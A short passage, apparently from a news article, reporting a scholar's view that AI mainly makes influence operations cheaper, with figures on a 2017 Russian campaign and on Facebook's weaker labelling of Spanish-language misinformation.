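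According to Overton, AI mostly makes influence operations cheaper. A Russian operation aimed at Americans in 2017 cost $12.2 million, and anyone running a campaign in Spanish might once have had to hire a Spanish speaker, who could make the scheme easier to expose. Now one person with little money and no Spanish can generate the text, audio and video. Small mistakes in idiom or grammar used to give false accounts away, but a well-trained model makes fewer of them. Content moderation was already weaker in Spanish. In one study Overton cited, Facebook failed to put warning labels on 70 per cent of misinformation in Spanish, compared with 29 per cent in English.

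People will not necessarily believe AI disinformation more often because it is cheaper to produce, and much of Overton's argument is a forecast. He accepted another scholar's description of AI disinformation as more "an evolution than a revolution".
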